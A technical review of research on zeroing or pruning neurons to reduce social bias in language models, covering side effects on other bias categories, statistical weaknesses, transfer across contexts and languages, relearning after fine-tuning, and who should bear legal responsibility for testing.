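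Hardly anyone seems to have tested unit-level unlearning by group. Researchers mostly check overall ability or performance on a general retain set. Li and colleagues used a test of general knowledge, and *Forget-It-All* (2026), which masks units in image generators, measures forgetting and image quality. Liu and colleagues tested MANU on a retain set and on questions about real celebrities. Raising the share of pruned units from 2% to 10% in LLaVA lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on the forget set but by 10.7 on the retain set. That retain-set loss could be spread evenly or fall mostly on a few kinds of people. A good way to find out would be to repeat De Min and colleagues' experiment with unit pruning as an additional method and report the signed change for every group.

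## Side effects on other groups in language models

Zeroing units to reduce one bias in a language model can change other biases, and tests of general ability may not detect those changes. The most detailed evidence comes from Fairness Pruning, a method Martra and colleagues released in July 2026. They tested 20 edits on three small models, using both kinds of BBQ question in English and Spanish.

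### How Fairness Pruning selects units

The prompts cover age, gender, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, and religion. For English, Martra and colleagues chose 14 pairs of attributes and put each pair into five templates about work, public institutions, healthcare, social life and education. In one example, a Christian or a Muslim applies for a job, and the prompt stops at "The interviewer thought". The Spanish set has 100 pairs of prompts.

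For each prompt, the method records every feed-forward unit's activation at the input of the down projection and averages it over the tokens. If m1 and m2 are a unit's averages on the two prompts of a pair, then

BiasScore = average of |m1 − m2| over all pairs in the category

Suppose a unit averages 0.9 for the Christian applicant and 0.5 for the Muslim one in one pair, and 0.2 and 0.4 in a second pair. The differences are 0.4 and −0.2. The BiasScore averages their absolute values, which gives 0.3. Keeping the signs would give 0.1.

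BiasScore uses raw activations, so it favours units with generally large activations. The last layer had the highest average BiasScore in all 30 combinations of model, language and category. Martra and colleagues conclude that bias is concentrated there, but activations in that layer may just be larger. Dividing each difference by the unit's usual range would help distinguish these explanations.

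The researchers zeroed between 1 and 40 of the top-scoring units in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, a model with more Spanish in its training data. Forty units are about 0.03% of the feed-forward units in Llama-3.2-1B.

### What happened to the bias scores

On ambiguous BBQ questions, the bias score equals the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of opposite answers, divided by the number of questions. The religion category has 600 ambiguous questions, so the published scores can be converted back into numbers of answers. The table shows the English religion scores after zeroing religion units.

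| Model | Units zeroed | Ambiguous score (%) | Stereotyped minus opposite answers | Disambiguated score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 32 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00 | 30 | 4.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67 | 22 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67 | 40 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 36 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67 | 40 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50 | 9 | −1.67 |

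Zeroing five units in the smaller model reduced bias on ambiguous questions but increased it on disambiguated ones, and zeroing 40 increased it on both. In the larger model, zeroing 20 units removed most of the bias on ambiguous questions and reversed the sign of the bias score on disambiguated ones.

The five-unit edit to the smaller model also affected other categories. Its overall ambiguous score rose from 1.70% to 2.15%, the largest rise among the eight edits to that model. Since the religion score fell, answers in other categories must have moved towards stereotypes. Some of this movement could be an improvement, because the model originally leaned against racial stereotypes, with a score of −1.66%. The paper gives a separate post-edit score only for religion, so it doesn't show which other categories changed.

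In the Spanish results, zeroing age units also changed the religion score. Salamandra's answers already leaned against religious stereotypes, with an ambiguous score of −9.72%. Zeroing its top five age units moved the religion score to −14.81%, which is not an improvement because it is further from zero. Zeroing the top 20 moved it to −7.87%.

One edit can also have opposite effects on different prompts about the same kind of bias. Martra and colleagues zeroed five race units in Llama-3.2-1B and compared the model's continuations before and after. Given a prompt about a police officer approaching a Black man at night, the original model had the officer threaten to shoot him, while the edited model had the officer demand to search him. But when the prompt described a Latino family moving into a neighbourhood, the edited model wrote that the neighbours started to hate them, which the original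 had not. The researchers picked these examples to show the range of effects, so the examples don't show how common each effect is.

### Why ability tests missed the changes

Martra and colleagues measured general ability after four of the edits to Llama-3.2-1B, using five tests of language modelling, knowledge and reasoning. On average, the edited models kept 99.49% of their original scores. The five-unit religion edit kept 99.6%, so the changes in bias did not show up in these tests.

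The retention figure doesn't subtract what a model would score by guessing. Llama-3.2-1B answered 32.0% of MMLU questions correctly, and guessing gives 25%, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would still "retain" 78% of its score. The ability tests also didn't cover the 40-unit edit, any edit to Salamandra, or the 20-unit religion edit that reversed the sign in the larger Llama model. High retention also isn't guaranteed, since accuracy on general knowledge fell by about ten points when Gamboa and colleagues silenced bias units in Llama-3.1-8B.

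### Opposing units or noise?

Martra and colleagues attribute the reversals to the BiasScore being unsigned, so it doesn't show whether a unit pushes towards or against the stereotype. If the top five units mostly push towards it and the next 35 mostly push against it, zeroing the top five reduces bias but zeroing all 40 increases it. When they zeroed only the highest-scoring religion unit, five of nine continuations didn't change. They conclude that such units regulate bias within a redundant system rather than storing it.

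As further evidence, they point out that the overall ambiguous and disambiguated scores moved in opposite directions in six of the eight edits to Llama-3.2-1B. This is weak support, since eight coin tosses give six or more heads about 14% of the time.

The changes could also be noise. Martra and colleagues report no margins of error for the bias scores. They fixed the random seed, so repeating a test should give the same result, but a different set of questions might not. Gamboa and colleagues report a spread of at most 0.007 in their bias scores over five runs, but this doesn't measure how much the results depend on the choice of questions.

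The fall from 5.33% to 3.67% is a net change of only ten answers, which could result from five answers switching from the stereotyped person to the other. Even if no answer switched the other way, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06. If 30 answers switched one way and 25 the other, p would be about 0.6. The published scores are consistent with either case. The net change of 27 answers in the larger model is harder to attribute to chance. If all the changes were switches between the two people, it would be statistically significant as long as fewer than about 47 answers switched in total.

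These calculations treat the questions as independent, but they are not, because many share a template. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues, 2025) reports that the English religion questions come from 25 templates, an average of 24 ambiguous questions per template. One template could therefore account for the whole change in either model. The Spanish religion set has 648 questions from 16 templates, and 216 of the questions are ambiguous. Salamandra's shift from −9.72% to −14.81% is a net change of 11 answers out of those 216.

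Small models may also assign nearly equal probabilities to the two people in many questions. Llama-3.2-1B answered 52.3% of disambiguated questions correctly, even though the text contained the answer. Almost any small change to such a model could flip some answers in either direction. Zeroing the same number of random units in the same layers would show how often this happens, but the paper has no such control for its bias scores.

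Martra and colleagues propose new pairs of prompts in which one prompt is known to produce a biased response, so that the score can be positive or negative. The score would still measure how a unit responds rather than how it affects the answer.

Editing neurons chosen by their effect on the model's answer can also have side effects. Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, used integrated gradients to find units in BERT that make it fill a blank with the stereotyped group. They zeroed the units for one category and measured how much perplexity rose on stereotypes from that category and from the others.

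| Model | Increase on the target category | Increase on other categories |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, cased | 1.93 | 1.30 |
| BERT-base, uncased | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| BERT-large, cased | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| BERT-large, uncased | 1.75 | 1.42 |

It isn't clear whether 0 or 1 means no change on this scale, but either way perplexity rose considerably on the other categories. Voria and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as selective. The model may have become less confident in other stereotypes too, which would be welcome, or worse at filling blanks in general. Testing the model on sentences with no stereotype would help distinguish these possibilities.

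### Units shared between categories

An edit aimed at one category is more likely to affect another if the two share units. Martra and colleagues measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For the top 1% of units in the two Llama models, the index ranged from 0.204 to 0.324 between pairs of categories.

The published range corresponds to each pair of categories sharing between 34% and 49% of their units, so it doesn't support their interpretation that at least two thirds of each category's units are unique to it. For example, if two lists of 100 units share 46, they contain 154 different units in total. The index is then 46/154 = 0.30, although each list shares nearly half its units with the other.

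Salamandra's lists overlap even more. For the top 0.1%, about 131 units, the index ranged from 0.344 to 0.550, so two categories shared between 51% and 71% of their units. Martra and colleagues attribute this to the concentration of the top units in the last layer, but concentration alone would produce much less overlap, because two random lists of 131 from that layer's 5,440 units would share only about three. The overlap could explain why zeroing age units changed the religion score, but the paper doesn't give the overlap for the few units that each edit zeroed.

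Gender had the least overlap with other categories in the Llama models. In Gamboa and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B, however, disability was the most separate, sharing an average of 14% of its units with each of the other categories, compared with 39% for socioeconomic status. They conclude that gender, nationality and social class are central to how models represent bias. They did not test whether zeroing the units for one of these categories changes the other categories more, which would be stronger evidence.

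### How common is spillover?

*No Free Lunch*, by Chand and colleagues, tests spillover between kinds of bias much more broadly, although none of its four techniques zeroes neurons. Logit steering finds a direction that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", and removes it from the output of the next-to-last layer. Activation patching removes the same direction in each of the last five layers. BiasEdit trains small networks to adjust the weights of one layer. Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid a particular bias.

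The researchers applied each technique to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, making 160 edits that each targeted gender, profession, race or religion. After each edit, they measured ICAT on all four categories. It improved significantly in 20.6% of results for the targeted category (33 of 160) and worsened significantly in 31.5% of results for the other three (about 151 of 480). These percentages count opposite outcomes, so they don't show whether harm was more common outside the targeted category than within it.

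The average changes suggest that much of the harm was not specific to untargeted categories. Edits aimed at race lowered the ICAT score for profession by 3.20 points, and edits aimed at profession lowered it by 3.16. Fewer than half of the edits reduced the stereotype score for their target category. BiasEdit did so in 72.5% of its runs and logit steering in 35%. In many cases, therefore, the technique failed to reduce the bias it targeted, rather than trading one bias for another.

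Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations from edits aimed at other categories. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion in close connection with gender, race and profession. They also note that the religion set is small. It has 78 items, so one changed preference moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. At a language modelling score of 90, that alone can move ICAT by 2.3 points.

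Some of the apparent reductions in stereotyping came with serious damage to language modelling. The three largest reductions in untargeted categories all came from BiasEdit, and in one of those cases the language modelling score fell by more than 20%.

Combining results from different types of question can also hide spillover. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to prefer correct answers to BBQ questions about gender. Accuracy rose in every category across ambiguous and disambiguated questions combined. But accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models (p < 0.001). Llama's accuracy also fell on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability.

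The decline could mean that the models became more willing to name a person without becoming more stereotyped, but Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy and not the bias score. Their result still shows why the two types of question need separate figures. A related reason, given in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), is that a feature carrying bias in one format can help a model distinguish people legitimately in another.

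### When other biases improve

Spillover can also be beneficial. For example, strengthening units identified using questions about race reduced gender bias. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that debiasing only for gender and race also improved scores for socioeconomic status, nationality, religion and physical appearance.

Attention Pruning gave similar results across six models. The method, introduced by Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, removes whole attention heads instead of single units. Testing every combination of heads would take far too long, so the researchers trained two small networks to predict how a combination affects gender bias and perplexity, then searched for one that keeps both low. They measured bias by asking how toxic a model's text is for each subgroup. If T_g is the toxicity for subgroup g and T is the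 average over subgroups, then

bias = sum of |T − T_g| over all subgroups

Dasu and colleagues chose attention heads to reduce gender bias, then measured four other kinds of bias. The table shows the percentage change in each kind of bias and in perplexity for three of the models.

| Model | Gender | Race | Nationality | Sexual orientation | Age | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −37 | −31 | −28 | −19 | −57 | +19 |
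| GPT-J-6B | −41 | −26 | −22 | −23 | −65 | +13 |
| Llama-2-7B | −21 | −16 | −14 | −20 | −42 | +6 |

All four of the other biases fell in all six models. The researchers give no margins of error, but 24 improvements out of 24 are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The improvements may not mean that different biases share the same heads, because the bias measure falls whenever a model's text becomes less toxic for every subgroup in the same proportion. If toxicity is 0.3 for one subgroup and 0.1 for another, the bias is 0.2. Halving both values halves the bias, but the first subgroup's toxicity is still three times the second's.

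Damaging a model can also lower its measured bias. Dasu and colleagues acknowledge that meaningless text has low bias by default. In their main comparison, removing random attention heads gave GPT-Neo-125M its lowest gender bias, 0.168, but raised perplexity to about 54 million. In GPT-2, the best random selection reduced gender bias by three quarters as much as Attention Pruning did, with somewhat higher perplexity. Testing the other biases after random pruning would show how much of their improvement depends on which heads are removed.

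### A test plan

A thorough test of a neuron edit on BBQ would have five steps:

1. Record the original model's answer to every question, including questions in categories the edit doesn't target.
2. Zero the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 units. Repeat each edit with many random sets of the same size from the same layers.
3. For each category and question type, report accuracy, the share of "unknown" answers, and the bias score before and after the edit, with its sign.
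4. Count the answers that changed in each direction, as well as the net change. Calculate margins of error by resampling whole templates instead of single questions.
5. Choose the number of units using half of the templates, then report results on the other half.

The fourth step can use McNemar's test, which Paraschou and colleagues used. It compares the number of answers an edit corrected with the number it broke. If 40 answers became correct and 20 became incorrect, the test statistic is (40 − 20)²/(40 + 20) = 6.7, and p is about 0.01. If 140 became correct and 120 incorrect, the net gain is still 20, but the statistic is only 1.5 and p is about 0.2. The test assumes that the questions are independent, so resampling templates is still necessary.

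Categories with few questions can reveal only large changes in bias. Suppose an edit makes 5% of ambiguous answers switch at random from one person to the other. For religion, that is 30 switches in 600 questions, and random variation could move the bias score by about 3.6 percentage points in either direction. For race and ethnicity, which has 3,440 ambiguous questions, the score could move by about 1.5 points. Detecting smaller changes in religious bias would require more templates, because extra versions of the existing ones add little independent evidence.

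Testing nine categories, two question types and five cutoffs gives 90 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, four or five would look significant even if the edit had no effect, so the analysis needs a correction for multiple comparisons. BBQ also identifies most groups explicitly, so biases triggered by names associated with a particular race need a separate test.

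## Whether an edit holds in new contexts and after further training

An edit can work on the prompts a researcher used to find the units but fail on others, and it can stop working after further training. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) used names to signal race and studied how well pruning carries over to new prompts.

### From one product to another

Ma and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for advice about buying things. In a typical prompt, the user wants to buy a chair from a seller named Jamal Washington or Hunter Becker and asks for an opening offer in dollars. The researchers used 64 names and collected 100 answers for each pairing of name and product. They started with 30 products and kept the ten whose answers differed most between Black- and white-associated names.

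They measured each gap as a standardised mean difference:

SMD = (mean offer for Black-associated names − mean offer for white-associated names)/pooled standard deviation

If the mean offers are $400 and $430 and the standard deviation is $50, the SMD is −0.6. The unedited model's SMD averaged −0.59 over the ten products, so the model made lower offers to sellers with Black-associated names.

The researchers scored each unit by multiplying its activation by its outgoing weights, adding up the results over the prompt and averaging them over the names in each group. They then zeroed the units that ranked in the top 40% for Black-associated names but outside the top 35% for white-associated ones. This rule can pick units whose ranks barely differ between the groups and miss units whose ranks differ more. For example, a unit in the top 39% for Black-associated names and the top 36% for white-associated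 ones qualifies, but one in the top 1% and the top 34% does not. Because the two cutoffs differ by five percentage points, the rule also selects at least 5% of all units for each prompt, far more than the 0.03% or so of feed-forward units changed by the largest edits in the Fairness Pruning experiments.

The table shows the average SMD on the ten products. For the last two rows, the researchers zeroed only the components that qualified on all nine prompts listed. The nine prompts on other subjects cover services such as tax preparation, activities such as skiing, and personal finance. For comparison, the researchers also zeroed whole attention heads that focus strongly on the name.

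| Prompts used to choose components | Units | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Nine prompts on other subjects | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Ma and colleagues almost closed the racial gap by pruning units they had chosen using the same prompt they tested on. Pruning units chosen using other subjects removed only 37% of the gap, and pruning attention heads chosen that way removed almost none. They conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context.

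The size of the edit could explain some of this pattern. Few units qualify on nine prompts about different subjects, and the paper notes that this version of the edit changed the model least, so it might have reduced the gap less because it removed fewer units. Zeroing the same number of units in every condition would test this. The paper's introduction describes the 37% reduction as transfer from financial decisions to purchases, but the units also had to qualify on services and activities. Nobody tested units chosen from the finance prompts alone.

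Ma and colleagues also compared the lists of units. Of the units that qualified on a prompt about another subject, only 12% to 16% also qualified for a given product. Services overlapped most with purchases, and leisure activities overlapped least. If 5% of all units qualify for a product, 5% of a random list would also qualify by chance, and more would if the product's list is longer. The observed overlap is therefore at most about three times what chance would produce.

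### What the edit might have changed instead

The units may respond partly to surnames. The paper lists one surname for each group, Washington for the Black-associated first names and Becker for the white-associated ones. A unit that responds to "Washington" in any context, even as the name of the city, could qualify on every prompt. The researchers apparently used the same names to find the units and to test the edit, so the near-perfect result for a single product may not hold for sellers with other names.

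An edit can also shrink the SMD without changing the gap in dollars. If the offers still differ by $30 but the standard deviation doubles from $50 to $100, the SMD shrinks from −0.6 to −0.3. Ma and colleagues also used a second measure, which compares the two distributions of offers without dividing by their spread. They found a similar pattern.

Their check for damage to the model was much weaker. They counted an answer as acceptable if it contained a number within the range of the unedited model's answers, and at least 98% of answers passed for every product and edit. The range covered all the products together, so an offer for a chair could pass even if it suited a car better. A model that suggested $500 for everything would have no racial gap and could pass every time. Because at least 5% of the units were zeroed for a single prompt, tests of knowledge, reasoning and ordinary writing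 seem essential.

### Who should be legally responsible?

Ma and colleagues, who published the paper at a June 2025 conference on fairness and accountability, use these results to argue that the law should place some of the responsibility for bias on the companies that deploy a model. They reason that if a few units caused racial bias in every context, the developer could remove them once and every company using the model would benefit. If bias instead depends on context, the developer would have to predict every use of the model and might need private data to test it. The company that deploys the model knows how it uses the model and can test for bias there.

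Ma and colleagues see support for this in the European Union's AI Act, which gives deployers of high-risk systems duties of their own. They also discuss *Mobley v. Workday*, a US employment discrimination case in which the court accepted that a provider of software for screening job applicants could be liable, as an employer would be. A further question is whether liability should extend to a company that supplies a general-purpose model to such a provider. Ma and colleagues think that targeting the model's developer may be less effective unless the developer can get data about the specific use.

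In Stanford Law School's *Bias in Large Language Models—and Who Should Be Held Accountable*, co-author Julian Nyarko says there are still good reasons to hold developers accountable for some of the harm their models cause.

The experiment supports a modest version of the argument, that a developer's general test can miss bias that appears in a particular use, so someone has to test that use. It gives much less support for a rule about liability, because it covers only one model, one kind of bias, two groups and two ways of pruning. Other remedies, such as changing the training data, might carry over better to new contexts. Stanford Law School mentions hiring among the contexts tested, but none of the paper's prompts involves it.

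A company can find a bias in a model without being able to fix it. Stanford Law School gives the example of an online retailer that uses OpenAI's models to recommend products. The retailer can compare recommendations for different names, but it normally has no access to the model's weights and so can't zero any units. It would need the developer's help, a different model or a remedy that works from outside, such as changing the prompt. Holding the retailer liable would give it a reason to look for bias, but an effective remedy might still depend on the developer.

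### Other evidence on transfer

Some edits carry over better than Ma and colleagues' pruning did. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, for example, strengthening units found with three questions about race and problem-solving also weakened some other racial stereotypes. But transfer can be very uneven. In the I-CAN experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that units identified with questions about gender transferred most strongly. In Mistral-7B, zeroing them had the largest effect on every other category. The researchers suggest that models see more text about gender than about other categories in training, which might make the mechanisms they learn from it more general.

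An edit tested only in English could also leave much of the bias in other languages. Gamboa and colleagues found that bias units overlapped most between English and Chinese, at 30.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. Chinese and Filipino shared 12% in the same model and 6.6% in Olmo 3 7B. They attribute the difference to the amount of training text in each language. But their Filipino data covered only gender and sexual orientation, so differences in subject could explain some of the low overlap. Silencing units reduced bias most in German for Llama and Gemma, but least in German for Olmo.

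### When race is only implied

The names in Ma and colleagues' prompts suggest race without stating it. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, used sentences from hospital notes to compare direct cues, which name the patient's race, with indirect ones, such as a mention of a Spanish interpreter or the patient's country of origin.

For each kind of cue, Hu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the patient's race from the model's final residual stream. The classifier gives a direction for each racial group. They then searched the last four layers for feed-forward units whose output vectors point in nearly the same direction as a group's, and kept those that promote words related to that group.

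The resulting lists overlapped only partly. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B's last layer, which promotes "Chinese" and "Beijing", appeared on both lists for Asian patients. In general, units found with direct cues promoted words such as "Asian" and "African", while units found with indirect cues promoted the names of countries and regions. Some associations reflect the particular hospital data. For example, the units that indirect cues linked to white patients often promote words about Russia, because Russian was the most common language mentioned for white patients.

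To test whether the units affect answers, the researchers asked three models to infer a patient's race from indirect cues alone. They then tried to correct each model's most common mistake by making the activations of units linked to the wrong answer strongly negative. They multiplied positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, so an activation of 2 or −2 became −10. The table shows how many of these mistakes they corrected using the units found with direct cues.

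| Model | Total errors | Most common error | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36 | White patient labelled Asian (27) | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | White patient labelled Black (16) | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 413 | White patient labelled Asian (395) | About 80 |

Reversing the units from direct cues stopped every model from repeating its original mistake, even though the notes contained only indirect cues. Reversing the units from indirect cues left some of the mistakes in place. Hu and colleagues suggest that many parts of a model can process an indirect cue, so other parts compensate when one group of units changes.

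A simpler explanation is that the model has to answer with a racial label, and the direct units promote the words in those labels. Reversing units that promote "Asian" makes that answer less likely whatever the notes contain. The researchers report the effect on patients whom the models had mislabelled, so it is unclear how many correctly labelled Asian patients the edit would cause the models to mislabel. They also did not test whether the same units influence a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, where the answer doesn't name a race.

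Zeroing the units might not have had the same effect as multiplying their activations by 5. When Llama mislabelled white patients as Asian, the direct units for "Asian" had an average activation of −0.59, so they were already pushing slightly against that answer. Multiplying by 5 strengthens this push to about −3, while zeroing would remove it. The "Asian" units from indirect cues had a positive average activation, but changing them had less effect, so activation alone would again have been a poor guide to which units to edit.

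### Relearning a removed concept

Further training can restore an ability even after an edit removes a large part of the network. Lo, Cohen and Barez demonstrated this in three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024). They trained the models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked the units by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, zeroed the top half and trained the models again on the same task.

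The table gives F1, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of all names that the model finds.

| Model and units zeroed | Before | After zeroing | 2 epochs later | 8 epochs later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name units | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name units | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random units | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

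DistilBERT recovered almost completely in two epochs. The surviving units that took over tended to be in earlier layers. Adjusted for layer size, the last layer's share of the units that responded most strongly to place names fell from 22.1% before the edit to 9.0% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 13.5% to 20.1%. In GPT-2, the units spread more evenly across the layers.

Many of the units that took over had previously responded to related words, and some came to respond to both old and new concepts. One unit in DistilBERT originally responded to "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After two epochs, its strongest responses included "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight, they included "Bronze" again, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Zeroing this unit in a second edit would therefore affect more than place names. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between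 a unit's old and new functions is only a tendency.

The models originally learned the task in three epochs, so two epochs of retraining on the same data could account for much of their fast recovery even if the edit had erased everything. Training a comparable network that had never learned the task would show how much of the recovery depended on information that survived the edit. The DistilGPT2 results also raise doubts about the ranking, because zeroing random units did more damage than zeroing the supposed place-name units, and the model recovered from it more slowly.

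### Can a zeroed unit come back?

Whether an edited unit can recover during further training depends on which weights the editor zeroed. A gated unit has gate, input and output weight vectors, and the gradient for each depends on the other two. If only the output vector is zero, the unit still has an activation, so the next training step can change the output vector and the unit can start working again. The same is true if only the gate vector or only the input vector is zero.

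If all three of a unit's weight vectors are zero, as in Fairness Pruning, their gradients are also zero, and ordinary gradient-based training leaves the unit inactive. Zeroing only one vector has the same immediate effect, but zeroing all three makes the edit to that unit more durable. Other units can still learn the behaviour, however.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

Fine-tuning a model for some other purpose can also undo an edit, and developers do this much more often than they retrain a model on exactly the behaviour an editor removed. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) used three methods that change a model's weights to replace facts, then fine-tuned the edited models on common-sense or general-knowledge questions. It covered 254 combinations of model, data, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning.

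How well edits survived fine-tuning varied widely. After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer 93.2% of the time. This fell to 50.5% after fine-tuning with LoRA and 24.4% after fine-tuning all the weights. With another method, MEMIT, 1,000 edits to GPT-J had a success rate of 99.1%, which fell only to 98.7% after full fine-tuning and 84.5% after LoRA. Full fine-tuning lowered the success rate more on average, but LoRA, the lighter method, lowered it more in this GPT-J test.

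Cheng and colleagues found that freezing the edited layers did not protect the edits. Fine-tuning only the other layers erased more edits than fine-tuning the whole model did. A frozen edit still depends on the activations it receives and on how later layers use its output, so changes to other layers can undo its effect.

These edits insert facts rather than silence units, so the rates may not apply to neuron editing, but debiasing edits can face the same problem. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) examined image generators. For example, an edit might reduce gender stereotypes in pictures of a "CEO", and a user might later fine-tune the model to imitate an artistic style. Some editing methods produced more durable edits than others, and the paper recommends editing again or finding new safeguards after each fine-tuning.

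### When the location goes out of date

Editing again may require a new search, because training can change which parts of a model matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, some of whom also developed CLUE, tracked these changes in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their components are whole weight matrices, and they measured how much the connections between them affect each task. To see how far a task's circuit moved during fine-tuning, they added up the absolute changes in these effects:

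circuit distance = sum of |effect after − effect before| over all connections

If one connection's effect falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the two changes of 0.3 add up to a distance of 0.6, even though the total effect is unchanged. The researchers then rescaled this sum to make tasks comparable.

Circuits moved even for examples that the model answered perfectly before fine-tuning. The attention components changed more than the feed-forward ones, which suggests that edits to attention heads may become outdated sooner than edits to feed-forward units. But feed-forward units can move too, as the bias units did when retraining turned RoBERTa into FairBERTa. This measure also wouldn't detect a change in which units matter within a matrix if the matrix as a whole stayed important.

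Some of the circuits' apparent movement during fine-tuning may be measurement noise, since circuits found from two random samples of the same data often differed considerably, especially in attention. Measuring the distance between two such circuits in an unchanged model would give a baseline for comparison.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether locating important components before training helps in choosing which ones to train. They fine-tuned only the 800 components that seemed most important before training, or only 800 random components with the same mix of attention and feed-forward matrices. On arithmetic, both did better than training the whole model, but the components chosen for importance had no clear advantage over the random ones.

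They argue that localisation looks more useful for factual knowledge because feed-forward circuits move less. Their unlearning results offer limited support. On WMDP's biology questions, training the localised components reduced accuracy to 26.4%, compared with 28.4% for random components, and left general performance 1.6 points higher. When the task was continuing repeated text, the differences were 0.3 and 0.8 points. The advantage for knowledge is larger but still small, and both WMDP scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, which leaves little room for a difference.

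Accuracy on arithmetic improved when the researchers first fine-tuned a whole model, found its new circuit, and then used that circuit to choose which components to train from the start. This requires training the model twice, so it isn't yet a practical shortcut. But it suggests that a list of units that was right for the original model can be wrong after fine-tuning.

### Testing again after every fine-tune

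An editor should treat a fine-tuned model as a new model and repeat all the bias, ability and side-effect tests. A good basis for this is Cheng and colleagues' design, which compares four versions of a model: the original, one with only the edit, one with only the fine-tuning, and one with the edit followed by the fine-tuning. The version with only fine-tuning matters because the new training may reduce or increase bias by itself.

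Researchers also need to report results for individual answers. Cheng and colleagues calculate a flip ratio, the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. For example, an edit might stop a model from giving stereotyped answers to 60 of 100 questions. After fine-tuning, 45 of those 60 answers are still free of stereotypes, and 15 of the other 40 have become so. The total is still 60, but the flip ratio is 25% because 15 of the original 60 successes have reversed.

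If the bias has returned, zeroing the same units again may do nothing, because they may still be inactive while others produce the behaviour. The editor should score the units again, using prompts from the model's actual use, and compare the new edit with an edit to random units. Damage can also build up over repeated edits, as it did when researchers removed many memorised passages in sequence. Where possible, it is safer to finish the fine-tuning and then edit once.

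This is a more direct reason for deployers to test than Ma and colleagues' pruning results. A developer can test the model it releases, but if a deployer fine-tunes that model privately, only the deployer can test the version people will use.
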